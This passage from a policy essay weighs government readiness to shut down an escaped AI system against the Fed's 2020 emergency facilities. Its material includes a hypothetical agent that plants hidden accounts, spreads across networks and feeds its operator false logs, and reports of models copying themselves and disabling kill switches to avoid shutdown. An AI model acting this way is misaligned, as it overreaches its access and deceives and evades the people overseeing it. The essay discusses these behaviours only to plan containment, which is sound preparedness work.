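The Fed's lawyers knew in 2020 which law they would use, but officials facing an escaped AI might not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to such a system at short notice. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. A useful file would therefore contain a draft court application as well as a legal opinion. The Future Society, a nonprofit, already works with officials to test how existing AI laws would cope with a national security crisis, and that work could supply much of the file's content.

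Standing contracts are further along for evaluators than for cloud providers. The State of California asked about placing independent verifiers in all large developers' labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for embedded evaluators, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. An evaluator who already knew the model and had signed the confidentiality terms could start testing a repair on the first day.

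A cloud provider's agreement would name the person to call at night and the evidence that person needs before switching off a customer. It would also have to settle who pays if the shutdown order was wrong. A government could promise to cover the losses of a provider that acts in good faith on a signed order, much as the Treasury protected the Fed in 2020.

The roster would include a lawyer, an official who can sign, an engineer from each large developer and a contact at each large host, each with a deputy. Bureau of AI similarly advises companies to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of escalation. Members would rotate, as the New York Fed's staff did in 2020.

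### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the network agent has many customers. Most use it through the developer's own service, but, as in a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, one mid-sized firm runs a licensed copy in a leased data centre, outside the developer's operational control. After an update, the agent starts creating hidden accounts on customers' networks and using them to enter other organisations.

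The table divides the response into the same three intervals as the Fed's. The hours are invented, and each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Interval | Step | Nothing ready | Papers and contacts ready | Also monitored and rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to decision | Trace the hidden accounts to the agent | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| | Reach an official who can act | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| | Agree that the trigger applies | 10 | 4 | 4 |
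| Decision to order | Settle the legal authority | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| | Write the order | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Order to containment | Suspend the developer's service | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| | Get the data centre's cooperation | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| | Stop the licensed copy and close the hidden accounts | 48 | 48 | 20 |
| Total | | 150 | 97 | 46 |

Having papers and contacts ready saves 53 hours. About half of that comes from cutting the time between the decision and the order from 30 hours to 3. The time from order to containment only falls from 68 hours to 58, because prepared documents don't help find hidden accounts. Different assumptions would change the totals, but drafting in advance would still save the most time on deciding, authorising and writing.

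The slowest step may be tracing the agent, which comes before any of this. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 54 days to record what its agent had done. If tracing took that long here, the 53 hours would be less than 4 per cent of the total.

### A promise contains nothing

The Fed's announcements could calm a market before the Fed had lent anything, but a promise to contain a faulty model has no such effect. In the example, officials with papers ready sign the order at hour 39, and the licensed copy runs for up to another 58 hours. If it enters a new organisation every four hours, it reaches up to 14 more in that time.

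A warning has some value because a hospital that hears about the hidden accounts can look for them. Warnings matter most when thieves have stolen a model's weights, because an order to the developer doesn't affect the stolen copy. The most useful documents in that case would be the warning to defenders and a request that cloud providers search their machines for the copy.

Speed of execution matters more for AI than it did for the Fed, but the 2020 dates show no gain in that speed. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, and better drafting can't fix it.

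The quickest facilities of 2020 used systems that were already running, which suggests that AI companies should install and test shutdown controls before anyone needs them. California asked for advice on having an independent body verify these controls on an ongoing basis, which would be a better safeguard than a company's written assurance.

The AI equivalent of a ready-made facility would also include drills. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers hold regular exercises, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes emergency exercises with AI scenarios among its criteria for rating countries. Developers can practise more realistically than the Fed, which can't make emergency loans as a test. A developer could switch off a real model for a few volunteer customers, move them to an earlier version and time the process.

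Some incidents will still move too fast for anyone to issue an order. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Officials make the whole decision in advance, so no one has to consult a lawyer during the incident. For a system that actively resists control, he prefers a planned series of steps that people authorise one at a time, because such a system adapts to each response.

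### No earlier crisis to copy

The Fed's 2020 documents worked partly because the Fed had tried them in 2008. Nobody has used an AI plan in a catastrophe, so a first draft will contain mistakes that people will find only by using it.

But the original PDCF had no earlier version either, and its designers relied on what they already knew about the repo market. AI planners can likewise prepare by studying cloud hosting and model deployment and borrowing from fields with more experience. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness and suggests adapting existing practice. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on the rules for aviation, nuclear power and the life sciences. Under this proposal, a developer would notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident so that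 officials could coordinate containment, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

China added AI security to its existing national emergency plan in February 2025, listing it alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, and national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least dozens of people or causes billions of dollars of damage, to match the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. With a shared threshold, an existing emergency command could take charge without first debating what kind of event it faced.

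Public health is a useful model for acting on incomplete evidence and for deciding who declares an emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and looks to pandemic frameworks for lessons. The comparison is limited because health officials can often study one disease for years, while two AI incidents may have little in common.

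American officials also have one real order to work from, the June directive. The Commerce Department's lawyers could turn it into a template, as the New York Fed's lawyers did with their old agreements. They would need to add the narrower measures it lacked and a section for the evidence.

### Papers that go out of date

Commercial paper worked much the same way in 2020 as in 2008. But AI models change within months, so a list of model names, hosts and controls could be wrong by the time officials need it.

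The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary annually update its definitions of covered companies and models, which may be too slow. The bill covers models developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If prices fall by a fifth, computing that would cost $120 million today would cost $96 million, and the bill would no longer cover a model developed with it, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

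Drafters can limit the damage by separating the parts that change quickly from the rest. The legal wording and the appeal procedure might last for years. The models, hosts, contacts and technical steps could go on a separate sheet that expires after three months. If the review is late, the old sheet should remain usable so that officials still have a plan in an emergency, and a named person should be accountable for the delay. Someone also has to track corrections so that a new draft doesn't lose them, as may have happened with the first CPFF term sheet of 2020.

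### Adversaries who read the plan

Publishing a term sheet helped the Fed because borrowers and investors had to know the terms. A published AI plan could also help criminals, foreign states or a model itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that people have already caught models responding to the prospect of a shutdown by trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. In the scenario by Colgan and colleagues, the agent sends its operator false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

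The Fed published its terms but kept its draft agreements confidential, and the same division would suit an AI plan. The public needs to know the triggers, the powers and the right of appeal. Contact details and technical steps can be limited to the people who will use them, as long as each hospital or power company has the pages that concern it. Planners should also keep the restricted part off any system the model can read.

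Secrecy will not last forever, so some measures must work even against an opponent that knows about them. Gruetzemacher recommends controls based on physical limits, such as rapid, manual-only shutdowns for energy systems. These controls also need testing, because cutting grid power may not stop a data centre. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent occasions when data centres lost their grid connection and backup power kept them running.

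### When the order is a mistake

Opening a facility that hardly anyone uses, like the 2020 CPFF, does little harm, but shutting down a model by mistake could disrupt everyone who depends on it. A ready-made shutdown order is also easier to sign on weak evidence.

Anthropic thought the June directive was such a mistake. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models had the same capability. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Anthropic does accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair process set out in law.

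The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that used the full 48 hours could spend a week under it before getting a first answer, though it could also go to a federal appeals court. Starting with the narrowest measure and letting orders lapse after 72 hours would limit the harm from a mistaken order more than a faster appeal would.

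### No central bank for AI

In 2020 the Fed could create the money it lent and, with the Treasury's approval, decide who received it. No single body has comparable power over AI. Colgan and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, each controlled by a different party. A developer can shut down its model, a data centre's operator can shut down the building, network companies can cut its connections, and a utility can cut its power. They find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

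In the example, the mid-sized firm running the licensed copy would probably fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The Secretary could send an order to the developer, but the developer can't switch that copy off. Officials could widen the definition of a covered company by rule, but they would have to do so before the emergency.

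The Fed also relied on other firms to run its facilities, and it had contracts with them. Standing agreements could similarly bind developers, hosts and evaluators within one country, if they are willing to sign. If a host refused, officials would still have to wait for a court.

An AI agent can run on computers in another country, and agreements are harder to reach across borders. An AI version of the Fed's swap lines with foreign central banks would be a set of agreements, signed before any emergency, in which each government promises to deliver the others' urgent orders to hosts on its own territory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading scientists have called for an international body to coordinate the containment of AI risks, and such a body could draft these agreements. China might not sign one with the United States, and then an American order could not reach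 a copy of the agent running in China.
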